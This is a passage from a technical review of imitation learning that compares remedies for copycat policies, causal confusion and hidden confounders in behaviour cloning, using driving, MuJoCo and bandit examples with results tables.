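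Their argument requires that every relevant situation occur in the data. Without the two odd frames, P(brake | pedestrian, light off) is undefined in the recordings, even if more like them are added. P(brake | pedestrian, do(light off)) is still defined, because an experimenter could switch off the light and watch the driver. The causal question is therefore still useful in situations missing from the recordings, and a policy's mistakes can easily lead it into such situations.

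### Three regimes and a reweighting method

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule and whether the demonstrator visits every state the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule, and the advice is to collect more data and use a flexible enough network. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the rule and also reaches states that the demonstrator never visits, so it needs a demonstrator it can query, as in DAgger. In the Goldilocks regime, between these two, the learner cannot represent the rule exactly, but the demonstrator visits every state at least occasionally. The density ratio of the learner's visits to the demonstrator's is therefore finite, and its maximum is the C in TCue, their bound on cloning's extra cost. They suspect that many real problems are of this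 kind.

Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), aims to remove C from the bound without asking the demonstrator anything new. It runs the learner in a simulator, estimates the density ratio for each recorded state, and retrains with each example weighted by its ratio. Then it repeats this with the new policy. The bound becomes Tu(e + g), where e is now the weighted error and g is the error in estimating the ratios.

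In the red-light example, the one recorded step with the brake on at a green light gets a weight of 40.

| State | Demonstrator's steps | Copycat's steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, brake on | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Green light, brake on | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Green light, throttle on | 39 | 0 | 0 |

The copycat's weighted error is 40 in 100, the same as its error on the road, and training no longer favours it. DAgger would get the same figure by collecting 40 new labels. But one recorded step now makes up 40% of the training loss, so a wrong label there could do great damage. Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking the weights towards 1 in practice.

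The ratio estimate also has to distinguish the states. If the light is missing from the inputs to both the policy and the estimator, all 61 recorded steps with the brake on get the same weight. The driver kept braking in 60 of them, so "keep braking" is still the best prediction.

A second version of ALICE compares the states that the learner and the demonstrator reach next, instead of their actions. It doesn't need a finite C, but the learner must be able to recover within a single step, which Spencer and colleagues themselves call a very strong requirement. A third version combines the first two. The paper reports no experiment in which any of these beat cloning, because cloning did so well on its benchmarks that it left no room for improvement.

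### Cloning with the previous action on standard tasks

Spencer and colleagues also added the previous action to the input of cloned policies, so their experiment is a partial check on the one by de Haan and colleagues. Each policy learned from 25 demonstrations. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
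| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |

Showing the learner its previous action made little difference in five of the seven tasks. It lowered the average score by 13% on Ant and 17% on Walker2d, though the scores varied so much that neither drop is conclusive.

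MountainCar is the only task here that de Haan and colleagues had also used, and the harm they found in it did not recur. The two results are compatible if 25 demonstrations are enough for this task, since de Haan and colleagues had found that more demonstrations could close the gap in some tasks. Spencer and colleagues say that better optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results wherever earlier papers had reported poor cloning. But they give no scores for Hopper or the Atari games with the previous action added, so they do not address the Pong result. They also ran no experiments with partial observation, where copycat behaviour is most likely.

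### When offline imitation is enough

The easy regime has since gained a much stronger theory. Under the assumptions described earlier, Foster and colleagues give an explicit bound on how far cloning falls short of the demonstrator. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses among N policies using n demonstrations, then with probability 1 − d its shortfall is at most

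8R ln(2N/d) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence, a reward of 1 for success and 1,400 demonstrations, the bound is 0.1, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The bound depends on the task's length if every step carries its own reward, because R then grows with the length, or if each step has its own network, because N then grows very quickly.

The proof measures error as the share of runs in which the learner and the demonstrator would disagree at least once, rather than the share of steps. This share is the same whichever of them is in control, because they act identically until the first disagreement. The share measured on demonstrations therefore also holds for rollouts. The copycat at the red light is wrong on only 1% of steps, but it disagrees with the driver at least once in every demonstration.

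Whether training produces a copycat depends heavily on whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule. On the red-light recording, a network that reads the light perfectly has a log loss of zero. A copycat that assigns the right probability to a change has a loss of about 5.6 per demonstration, and a network that reads the light correctly 97% of the time, with confidence to match, has a loss of about 13.3. Training therefore favors the perfect network if the learner can represent it, but favors the copycat over the network that is right 97% of the time.

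Foster and colleagues satisfied the assumption in their own tests by giving the learner the same type of network as the demonstrator. They list the failures found by de Haan and colleagues among the instabilities that probably occur in practice and that current theory is too coarse to capture.

They also describe short tasks in which asking the demonstrator still helps. Suppose the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second move. An offline learner has to master that rule, whereas a learner that can ask questions may get the first move wrong and just learn the correction.

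Querying the demonstrator also regains its advantage over learning offline when the demonstrator is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise, and a learner that should match the noise-free version. They prove that the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With noise in 20% of actions and a task of 30 steps, their formula multiplies the number of demonstrations by more than 1,200. Only about one run in 800 would contain no noise. If the learner can instead query the same noisy demonstrator in states the learner reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

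### Words and remedies

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Both sides describe a learner that relies on a spurious proxy. "Causal misidentification" refers to the mistaken reliance, and "covariate shift" refers to the change in inputs that exposes it. Whether Z counts as a confounder depends on whether one considers a single variable or everything the policy sees. The label makes little difference in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), which classes both papers as cases without an explicit unobserved confounder but still models the misleading correlation as a hidden confounder.

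If Spencer and colleagues are right about a given failure, more varied demonstrations and a better network should fix it. They concede that this remedy fails, even with unlimited data, when a cause of the demonstrator's action is unobserved. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. An engineer can test which case applies by training on increasingly large sets of demonstrations and checking whether the extra input does less harm in rollouts.

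If it does not shrink, the choice of remedy depends mostly on what is available.

| Remedy | Learner must act during training | New answers from the demonstrator | Rewards | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search by reward | Yes | None | Yes | Separate variables, and a proxy the policy can do without |
| Mask search by questions | Yes | Few | No | The same |
| DAgger | Yes | Many | No | A demonstrator who can label the learner's states |
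| ALICE with density ratios | Yes, in a simulator | None | No | A demonstrator who visits every state the learner reaches |

None of these is a general fix. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that each known case has needed either its own fix or resource-intensive queries to the demonstrator, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

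Guo and colleagues add a case in which a small network learns to correct a large, fixed robot policy by imitating a human operator who sometimes takes over. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. They prove that learning the correction with this input is equivalent to learning the operator's action directly, and conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut.

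The proof supports a weaker conclusion about the harm. With unlimited data and a large enough network, learning the operator's whole action would work well. It fails here because the network is small and was trained on only a handful of takeovers, which is the explanation Spencer and colleagues would give. Guo and colleagues withhold the large policy's action from the small network, which is closer to the fix de Haan and colleagues would choose. With two hours of human data, Guo and colleagues' full system raised a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

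## Simulated walkers that repeat their last movement

De Haan and colleagues gave their learners the previous action directly, whereas Wen and colleagues studied learners that have to infer it from consecutive frames. They used six standard tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a robot has to move forward as fast as it can. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a full humanlike body. In the sixth, Reacher, an arm has to reach a target.

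The demonstrators were reinforcement-learning policies with access to the full state. The learners saw only joint positions from two consecutive frames, without velocities or outside forces. They needed both frames to infer speed, but the change between frames also let them infer the last action. For example, if a robot's knee has straightened, its motor was probably pushing it straight.

Wen and colleagues give two conditions for copycat behaviour: strong correlation between successive actions, and past actions that are easy to recover. Results from Pong suggest that the second condition matters. Wen and colleagues told their reviewers that policies with history did not become copycats in Pong, whereas de Haan and colleagues had made Pong policies worse by printing the previous action on the screen. The two results are compatible if the action is easy to read from a printed digit but hard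 to infer from the game's own frames.

### Predicting actions from earlier actions

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues ran a policy, recorded its actions, and trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, without any observations. If a policy responds to its surroundings, some of its actions should be hard to predict this way. A low error means the actions follow mostly from earlier ones.

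The table gives the network's mean squared error on runs kept out of its training.

| Task (unit of error) | Demonstrator | Cloned from the full state, no history | Cloned from joint positions in two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (10⁻²) | 6.91 | 3.56 | 0.66 |
| Hopper (10⁻³) | 8.60 | 2.55 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid (10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 6.32 | 0.18 |
| Reacher (10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Walker2d (10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
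| HalfCheetah (10⁻²) | 9.81 | 3.32 | 2.97 |

In all six tasks, the cloned policy with history was more predictable than its demonstrator. In Hopper the error was eight times lower.

The middle column is included because a reviewer suggested another explanation for the drop. A cloned policy tends to average out the noise in its demonstrator's actions, so its own actions are smoother whether or not it copies its previous action. The reviewer was partly right. A policy without history shows nearly all of the drop in Reacher and HalfCheetah but almost none of it in Humanoid. Hopper is in between, so its fall from 8.60 to 1.07 overstates how much the policy copies.

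Across tasks, cloned policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the demonstrator's generally earned less reward. In Ant, however, the cloned policy still earned three quarters of the demonstrator's reward, even though the error in predicting its actions was about a tenth of the error for the demonstrator. Wen and colleagues treat predictability as a symptom of copying and do not claim that it determines reward on its own.

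The rollouts are easier to interpret. One Walker2d policy kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move, like the car that stays stopped at a green light.

### An adversary that knows the next action

Wen and colleagues' remedy splits the policy into an encoder, which compresses the two frames into a list of numbers e, and a decoder, which turns e into an action. In a copycat, e contains the previous action. An obvious fix is to train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from e, and to train the encoder to make the adversary fail. The encoder then maximises

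H(previous action | e),

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once one has e.

This removes too much, because consecutive actions are so alike that any e that predicts the next action also reveals most of the previous one. In the red-light example, the previous action is "brake" in 60 of the 99 predictions and "throttle" in 39, so its uncertainty is 0.97 bits. If a policy reads the light perfectly, its e matches the next action, which equals the previous one in 98 of 99 cases. Knowing e then leaves only 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the previous action, so this adversary would penalise reading the light almost as much as copying.

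The target-conditioned adversary receives the next action as well as e, so the encoder maximises H(previous | e, next). This splits into two terms:

H(previous | e, next) = H(previous | next) − I(previous; e | next).

The first term depends only on the demonstrations. The encoder can affect only the second term, which is the information that e adds about the previous action when the next action is already known.

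At the red light, this adversary has only 0.07 bits left to learn, all about the step where the light changes. In the 40 predictions where the driver's next action is "throttle", the previous action was "throttle" 39 times and "brake" once. An encoder that passes on the colour of the light does not help the adversary identify that one case, so it is not penalised, but an encoder that passes on the previous action is.

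The separation is probably less clean for a walking robot. A motor's last push changes the joint's speed, which the policy needs to know. Features that encode this speed may also contain information specific to the last action and not shared with the next one.

Wen and colleagues add an information bottleneck to discourage the encoder from passing on other irrelevant details. For each number in e, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training penalises any departure from a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. An encoder that always outputs those values incurs no penalty, but the draws then carry no information about its input. Training therefore favours passing on information only if that improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

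The encoder and decoder minimise the sum

error on the next action + 0.001 × bottleneck penalty − 2 × adversary's error on the previous action,

while the adversary is trained to reduce its own error.

### Rewards

The table shows average reward per episode. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Demonstrator |
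|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Adding history improved plain cloning in five of the six tasks, and the small drop in Humanoid is within the variation between training runs. These policies benefited from history but still relied on a proxy. An engineer who checked only whether the second frame raised the score would have missed the problem in Walker2d, where the remedy more than doubled the reward.

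In Hopper, Wen and colleagues also checked what information the encoder had kept by training a new network to predict the previous action from e and the next action. The network's error, in units of 10⁻³, was 0.38 for plain cloning and 5.97 with the target-conditioned adversary. Predicting from the next action alone gave an error of 5.00, so the adversary had removed nearly all of the excess information about the previous action. With the adversary, the policy's own error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.89 to 9.48 in the same units, but its reward also rose, from 293 to 683, even without the bottleneck.

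The policies with both components were less predictable than plain clones in every task. They were also less predictable than the demonstrators in Reacher (an error of 2.99 against 1.46) and Walker2d (3.07 against 2.47). A policy can become less predictable by moving erratically as well as by responding to its observations, so the diagnostic is better at detecting copying than at confirming that the problem has been fixed.

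The importance of each component depends on the task. In Hopper, the bottleneck alone scored 473, the target-conditioned adversary alone scored 683, and the two together scored 1,086. The bottleneck with an adversary that did not receive the next action scored only 322, as expected if such an adversary removes too much. But in Walker2d, that same combination scored 1,310, as good as the full method.

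History dropout, adapted from ChauffeurNet, scored below plain two-frame cloning in every task but Humanoid. Hiding the earlier frame hides the speed along with the last action. De Haan and colleagues' mask search scored only 145 in Hopper with 100 episodes of interaction, and about 224 with 1,000. One reviewer asked whether a recurrent network would avoid the problem by itself, since it must compress the past into a limited memory. The recurrent network did about as well as the two-frame policy in Hopper and HalfCheetah but far worse in Ant and Walker2d.

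The reviewers also objected that the demonstrations were unusually clean. When Wen and colleagues replaced 10% of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, their method scored −61 in Reacher and 154 in HalfCheetah, while plain cloning scored −68 and 97. Both differences are within the spread of the runs. Their gains with images were also small, and the paper leaves image-based control as an open problem.

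### Giving more weight to moments of change

The next remedy, in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), was aimed mainly at policies that use images. It changes how much each training example counts and leaves the network as it is. The paper starts from the rough condition that cloning favors the copycat when the copycat has a smaller error on the demonstrations than the policy that would earn the most reward. The red-light recording meets this condition, since the copycat's error is 1% and the light-reader's is 3%.

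The method raises the cost of the copycat's mistakes:

1. Train a small network to predict the demonstrator's next action from past actions only.
2. Measure its error on every training example. The error is large where the demonstrator did something that earlier actions did not foretell, such as pulling away when the light turned green.
3. Train the policy as usual, but give those examples, called keyframes, more weight.

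If the step where the light changes counts five times, the copycat's total error is 5 and the light-reader's is about 3.1, so training now favours the light-reader. ALICE, Spencer and colleagues' reweighting method, also puts more weight on this step, but it needs a simulator to calculate the weight, whereas keyframe weighting needs only the recording.

The driving test used the CARLA simulator in dense traffic. The table gives the share of episodes completed.

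| Policy | With a speed reading | Without a speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Seven frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Seven frames, DAgger with 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Seven frames, keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy received a speed reading, adding past frames made plain cloning worse, and the weighting only brought performance back to that of a single-frame policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was most of the useful information in the older frames. Without the speed reading, the policy needed those frames, and the weighting produced a real gain. The weighting also beat the adversary on image versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, the adversary scored 270, well below plain cloning's 615.

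A policy trained with AdaBoost, a standard method that gives more weight to examples the policy gets wrong, completed only 3% of episodes with the speed reading. With very large keyframe weights, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane because ordinary frames counted for too little. Mislabelled actions are another risk because past actions predict them badly, so keyframe weighting would treat them as keyframes.

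### Predicting the change in action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tries to block the shortcut through the design of the network. One part, the memory stream, takes all the frames and learns to predict the next action minus the previous one. The other part chooses the action, and receives only the current image and the memory stream's internal features, m. Errors in the chosen action are not used to update the memory stream, so they cannot train it to copy the previous action.

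They want m to contain what history reveals about the next action beyond what the previous action already reveals, which is I(m; next | previous). Given the previous action, the next action and the change determine each other, and this leads to a lower bound:

I(m; next | previous) ≥ H(change | previous) − H(change | m).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so learning to predict the change from m raises the bound. As Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, raising the bound does not guarantee that m excludes the previous action.

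The two-stream policy completed an average of 52.0 episodes in CARLA's dense traffic, in the training town and weather and without a speed reading. Keyframe weighting completed 41.9, plain cloning with history 34.1 and the adversary 31.2. With a memory stream trained to predict the previous action itself, the two-stream policy still completed 47.0, so much of the gain seems to come from separating the two streams, whatever the memory stream learns to predict.

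They also tested for copying by taking moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replacing all the earlier frames with copies of the current one. This makes the car appear to be standing still. A good driver on a clear road would pull away, but a policy that repeats its last movement would stay stopped. Plain cloning switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, keyframe weighting in 23.0%, and Chuang and colleagues' policy in 16.2%. This test gives more direct evidence of copying than the predictability score because it changes the history but not the current scene.

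### Penalising the leak without an adversary

In *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023), Seo, Hwang and colleagues address the same quantity as the target-conditioned adversary. They define leakage as any dependence between the learner's action and the demonstrator's previous action that remains once the demonstrator's next action is known. An adversary gives only a lower bound on leakage, because a weak adversary misses some of it. The adversary therefore has to keep improving while the encoder trains, which can make training unstable. Seo and colleagues instead calculate a statistic from the similarities between examples in each training batch and add it to the loss, which requires no second network.

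The remedies were compared on the same data, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly the demonstrator's level. The CARLA task used three frames, and the other tasks used two.

| Task | Plain cloning | Keyframe weighting | Change prediction | Adversary | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.5 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| Walker2d | 53.0 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.1 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
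| Ant | 56.3 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| CARLA, lane driving | 52.5 | 66.6 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

The older remedies often failed to beat plain cloning, and change prediction never beat it. Each of the four papers reports that its own method was the best of those that learn only from recordings, but each team set up its own tasks and networks, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of the four, including this one. Seo and colleagues also chose the strength of their penalty by its score in rollouts, and they know of no good way to choose it from recordings alone.

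It is also unclear whether less leakage explains the gains. In Walker2d with two frames, the penalty lowered measured leakage by only 1.5%, while the score rose by half. A second measure of leakage rose slightly. Among plain clones trained on different amounts of data, those with less leakage scored higher, but more data could both reduce leakage and raise scores.

### The same symptom in 2026

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reproduced the gap between good prediction and poor control in policies that use history. It offers two possible explanations. The policy may be copying previous actions, or a longer input may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. *BPP* (2026) examines whether methods now standard for robot arms, such as predicting several actions at once, reduce the problem of spurious correlations.

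Lee tried a form of keyframe weighting on the simulated drone, sampling frames up to ten times as often when the expert's command differed from the last one. The controller completed 28 of 180 missions after three rounds of DAgger with this weighting, compared with 38 after one round without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Replacing the last command with another frame's still changed the controller's output by 0.88 m/s, about as much as it changed the plain clone's.

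## Demonstrators who know something the learner cannot see

Two consecutive frames gave the simulated walkers most of what their demonstrators knew. In other tasks, the demonstrator acts on a fact that no frame contains. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that is not visible on the road. The ice is a hidden context, information that the demonstrator used but the learner cannot observe directly.

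History can help here, because if the tyres have just slipped, the road is probably icy. In the recordings, the car's speed is also a clue, because the drivers slowed down when they knew about the ice. A cloned policy learns to use both clues. Once the policy controls the car, the speed results from its own choices, but it still treats a high speed as a sign that the road is clear. A car that happens to be going fast therefore keeps going fast.

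### Two arms and one hidden fact

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and traces it to how the learner updates its probabilities. A gambling machine with two arms, A and B, illustrates the argument. One arm, equally likely to be A or B, is right for the whole episode. The right arm pays out with probability 0.8 and the wrong arm with probability 0.2. The demonstrator knows which arm is right and always pulls it. The learner sees only the pulls and payoffs.

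Suppose the learner picks its first arm at random and pulls A. If it treats this pull as the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

P(context | action, result) ∝ P(context) × P(action | context) × P(result | context, action),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The demonstrator would never pull A if B were right, so the middle factor is zero for B. The learner becomes certain that A is right, and no number of failed pulls can change that.

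Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner must treat its own action as an intervention, because it chose the action without knowing the context. The middle factor then drops out:

P(context | do(action), result) ∝ P(context) × P(result | context, action).

The learner can still learn from the result of its pull, but the pull itself carries no information.

| What has happened | Probability that A is right, pull treated as the demonstrator's | Probability that A is right, pull treated as the learner's own |
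|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The learner pulls A | 1 | 0.5 |
| The pull pays | 1 | 0.8 |
| The pull fails | 1 | 0.2 |

The last figure is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The first learner pulls A for the rest of the episode and is on the wrong arm in half of all episodes. If the second learner chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is right, its second pull is right 68% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it sees more results.

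On the demonstrator's recordings, the ranking is reversed. The first learner predicts every pull after the first with certainty, while the second gives the demonstrator's second pull an average probability of 0.68. Repeating the last pull is the best possible prediction here, so neither more recordings nor a larger network would remove the error. In the red-light example, by contrast, a policy that read the light perfectly would have done better than the copycat. This task has a true hidden confounder, unlike the benchmarks that de Haan et al. and Spencer et al. disagree about.

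Treating an action as an intervention requires knowing what causes what. For example, if pulling an arm made it the right one, the learner's own pull would be good evidence that the arm is right.

### Teaching with answers the learner does not see in its history

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching:

1. The learner predicts what the demonstrator would do next.
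2. It draws an action from its own prediction and carries it out.
3. The demonstrator, who knows the context, reveals the action they would have taken, and training penalises the learner for a poor prediction.
4. Training discards the demonstrator's answer, so that the history contains only the learner's actions and their results.

In these histories, the learner's actions carry no information about the context beyond what earlier results already revealed. A network trained to predict the demonstrator's answers therefore learns to rely on results.

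The procedure resembles DAgger, but *Shaking the foundations* points out that when the context is hidden from the learner, it needs the demonstrator's answers no matter how good its network is.

Self-delusion matters less when observations reveal the context quickly. With a thermometer on the dashboard, for example, the learner would hardly need the car's own speed as a clue to ice. Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest errors when the demonstrator is consistent and the world is noisy, or when the context always affects the demonstrator but affects what happens next only in some places. Ice is an example of the second case if drivers slow down everywhere but tyres slip only on bends.

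### A better demonstrator can produce a worse clone

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a machine with five arms and a demonstrator who sometimes pulled the wrong one. They ran each kind of learner three times, for 20 pulls each time. The learner that treated its own pulls as if the demonstrator had made them settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those runs it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of the 20 pulls gave a reward. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

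In the two-armed machine example, the effect of the learner's mistake depends on how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose the demonstrator is right 90% of the time. A learner that treats its own pull of A as the demonstrator's multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, then divides them by only four when the pull fails. Its probability for A rises from 0.5 to 0.69 after one failure. If the demonstrator is right only 60% of the time, the learner multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead, and its probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after the same failure.

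Over a long episode, the outcome depends on whether pulls or payoffs carry more weight on average. For this machine, they carry equal weight when the demonstrator is right exactly 80% of the time, the same as the reliability of the payoffs. The learner eventually finds the right arm if the demonstrator is less accurate than that, but can stay on the wrong arm forever if the demonstrator is more accurate.

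Swamy and colleagues, studying unobserved contexts, found similarly sharp boundaries between success and failure with five arms. They varied how often the demonstrator erred and how often the feedback was wrong, then checked whether each learner made more mistakes than the demonstrator after 2,000 pulls. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the demonstrator except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so contained no information. For the other learner, a slight change in either error rate could turn success into failure. When it failed, it kept pulling its first arm and was right in one episode out of five, no better than chance.

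Both learners applied Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities and differed only in the factor for the demonstrator's action. The experiment therefore isolates the mistaken inference, but it doesn't test whether trained networks make the same mistake.

Swamy and colleagues relate the benefit of a noisier demonstrator to the density ratio in Spencer and colleagues' analysis. A demonstrator who makes mistakes produces histories more like the learner's, so the recordings better cover the situations the learner will encounter.

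### What on-policy training guarantees

No training method can help if the learner's observations contain no information about the context. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. On an empty road, the car cannot tell that it should stop. If other cars slow down for several steps, it can infer that it should slow down too.

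The value of each action depends on the context, which the learner cannot see. Swamy and colleagues' identifiability condition requires some function of the history alone to come arbitrarily close to that value as the history grows, whether the learner or the demonstrator is acting. The two-armed machine satisfies this condition because enough payoffs reveal which arm is right.

Their main theorem concerns the average reward that the learner loses per step, compared with the demonstrator, in very long episodes.

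| Type of training | Bound on the average loss per step |
|---|---|
| On-policy with a demonstrator who answers questions, such as DAgger | Long-run error on the learner's own histories × cost of recovering from a mistake |
| On-policy without questions, such as GAIL | Long-run difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's runs |
| Off-policy, such as behavioural cloning | Sum of the errors at every step, including the earliest, plus a term for how slowly history reveals the context |

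If the context is identifiable and the policy class contains a suitable policy, the long-run errors of the on-policy methods can fall to zero, and the average loss then does too, despite early mistakes. Cloning has no such guarantee. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems its loss is about as large as the sum, even though its error at each later step vanishes.

On the two-armed machine, the clone has a 50% chance of error on the first pull and none afterwards when it is given the demonstrator's histories, so its expected number of errors is 0.5. In its own rollouts, it pulls the wrong arm half the time for as long as the episode lasts.

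Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that had to run at a target speed chosen at random for each episode. The demonstrator knew the target. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, the learner did not see the target until step 200.

Giving cloned policies the last five steps of history lowered their average reward. History caused no sharp drop in reward for DAgger policies, and those with history eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better than those without it. These results are stronger evidence that on-policy training prevents the harm than that it lets policies use history to earn more reward. The averages come from only four training runs.

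They conclude that interaction with the environment is necessary to rule out copying, and that offline remedies such as those of Wen and Chuang and their colleagues are hard to guarantee. This is right as a statement about guarantees across all such problems. Offline learning can still succeed in some cases, as the off-policy learner did over part of the range in their own five-armed test.

### When recordings cannot identify the right policy

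Counterfactual teaching needs a demonstrator who is present. *Shaking the foundations* calls it an open problem to learn the right policy from recordings alone. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action does not help, because it may come from a different context. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable, even if the data contain every possible sequence.

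In the two-armed machine example, the demonstrator never pulls the wrong arm, so the recordings don't show how often that arm pays. The figure of 0.2 in the earlier calculation came from the description of the machine. If the wrong arm also paid with probability 0.8, the recordings would look exactly the same, but a failed pull would give no evidence about which arm was right. The correct probability for A after a failure would then be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and no analysis of the recordings could show which value was correct.

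Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings are sufficient under strong assumptions. The context must stay fixed throughout each recording, and the demonstrator must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learner also needs infinitely many recordings of infinite length. It can then proceed as follows:

1. For each recording, estimate how the world responds to each action and how the demonstrator behaves.
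2. Treat each recording as a candidate for the present context.
3. Weight the candidates by how well they explain the results of the learner's own actions, ignoring how likely the demonstrator would have been to choose those actions.
4. Act on the weighted average of the demonstrator's behaviour in the candidates.

In a multi-armed bandit, the demonstrator would have to pull every arm sometimes, which is another way an imperfect demonstrator is more informative.

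In their practical method, the learner first explores the environment and uses the results to train a network that infers the context. It then labels the recordings with the network's estimates and trains a policy that takes the context as an input. This requires no rewards, and the demonstrator doesn't have to answer any queries. The resulting policy may still be slow to discover the context, because its training doesn't reward actions taken to reveal it.

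*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends training on recordings first and then fine-tuning on the correct distribution. Learning the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, takes a lot of data, but removing the delusion later takes little.

### Noise that affects both the action and the next state

A hidden variable can also mislead the learner when the demonstrator knows nothing about it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The recorded action is the pilot's intention plus the effect of the wind:

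recorded action at t = rule(state at t) + gust at t + gust at t−1.

The gust at t−1 also changed the previous action, which moved the drone to its present position. The gust therefore affects both the input and the output that the learner is trying to relate.

Suppose the pilot always tries to remove half of the drone's distance from the line. Each recorded action adds directly to the drone's position, and the gusts are independent with variance 1. When the drone is to the right of the line, it is partly because a gust pushed it there, and that gust is still pushing. The recorded actions therefore remove only a quarter of the distance on average, and a policy cloned from position to action learns that weaker correction. When the clone flies in the same wind, the wind weakens its correction again. The variance of its position is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot, so its typical distance from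 the line is about 2.8 instead of 2.

Swamy and colleagues correct for this with an instrumental variable, a standard tool in econometrics. An instrument is a variable that changes the input, is independent of the noise, and affects the output only through the input. The previous state meets all three conditions here. It helps determine the present state, and it precedes the gusts that affect the present action.

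In the drone example, one can calculate both estimates directly:

- Cloning divides the covariance of action and position by the variance of position: −1 / 4 = −0.25.
- The instrument replaces one of the positions with the previous one: −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's rule.

Neural networks need a more general procedure. Swamy and colleagues' DoubIL first clones the demonstrator, then uses a simulator to draw a new present state from each recorded previous state. The new state contains a fresh gust that is independent of the recorded action, so a second policy cloned from the new states and recorded actions can learn the rule. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against an adversary that predicts the policy's error at the present state from the previous state, until the adversary can no longer predict that error.

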